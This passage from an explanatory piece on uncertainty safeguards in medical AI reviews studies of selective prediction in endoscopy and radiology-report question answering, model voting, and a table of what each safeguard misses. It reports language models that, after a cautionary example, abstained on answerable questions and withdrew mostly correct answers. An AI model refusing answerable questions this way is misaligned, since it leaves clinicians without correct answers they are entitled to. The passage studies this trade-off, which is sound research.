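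Higher accuracy can also hide missed disease. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68% to 85% when the system answered only the quarter of cases where its confidence was highest. Even in that quarter, it detected only 61% of the abnormal cases. Most of the improvement came from correctly identifying normal images.

### The answers lost to caution

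Making a model more cautious can remove more good answers than bad ones. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) asked 13 language models 614 questions about written radiology reports. The reports contained no answer to 154 of the questions. Without examples in the prompt, the models gave false answers to 12–26% of those 154, though most had similar overall scores.

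The researchers first gave the models two examples of questions that had answers, then added an example of one that didn't. Twelve of the 13 models then abstained more often on questions that did have answers. Together, the models withdrew 272 answers to such questions, about three-quarters of which had been mostly right, and gave 55 fewer false answers. They lost nearly four good answers for each false one they avoided.

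A vote among the models worked better. When the researchers kept a model's answer only if enough of the others had also answered instead of abstaining, false answers fell by 4 percentage points without a detectable change in the overall score. This vote decided only whether to answer. Voting on the diagnosis itself is less reliable because models can make the same mistake.

### What each safeguard can detect

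In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana describe four things a system can do when its answer is uncertain: withhold the answer, pass the case to another model, pass it to a person, or report the uncertainty. All four depend on detecting when an answer is doubtful, and the safeguards above detect different kinds of doubt.

| Safeguard | Error it may catch | Error it may miss |
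|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | An answer to a question that lacks essential information | A wrong answer the model has no doubts about |
| Repeated questioning | A diagnosis that changes from one attempt to the next | A wrong diagnosis the model gives every time |
| Trained confidence | A doubtful statement in a report | A missed finding, which has no sentence to flag |
| Abstention on a finding | A doubtful finding, before it becomes the basis of a diagnosis | A clear finding attributed to the wrong disease |
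| Tested differential | A clear finding attributed to the wrong disease | An invented finding, or a disease missing from the list |

GPT-5's errors on the first RadLE test illustrate the difference. If it had mistaken Joubert syndrome for central pontine myelinolysis on all 15 attempts, the entropy would have been 0 and the filter would have missed the error. A differential could have exposed it, but only if the differential included Joubert syndrome.

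A differential would have been little help when GPT-5 reported cysts in two normal kidneys. Repeating the question might have caught the error if the cysts had appeared in only some of the answers. If they had appeared in all 15 answers, a radiologist would still have had to look at the kidneys.
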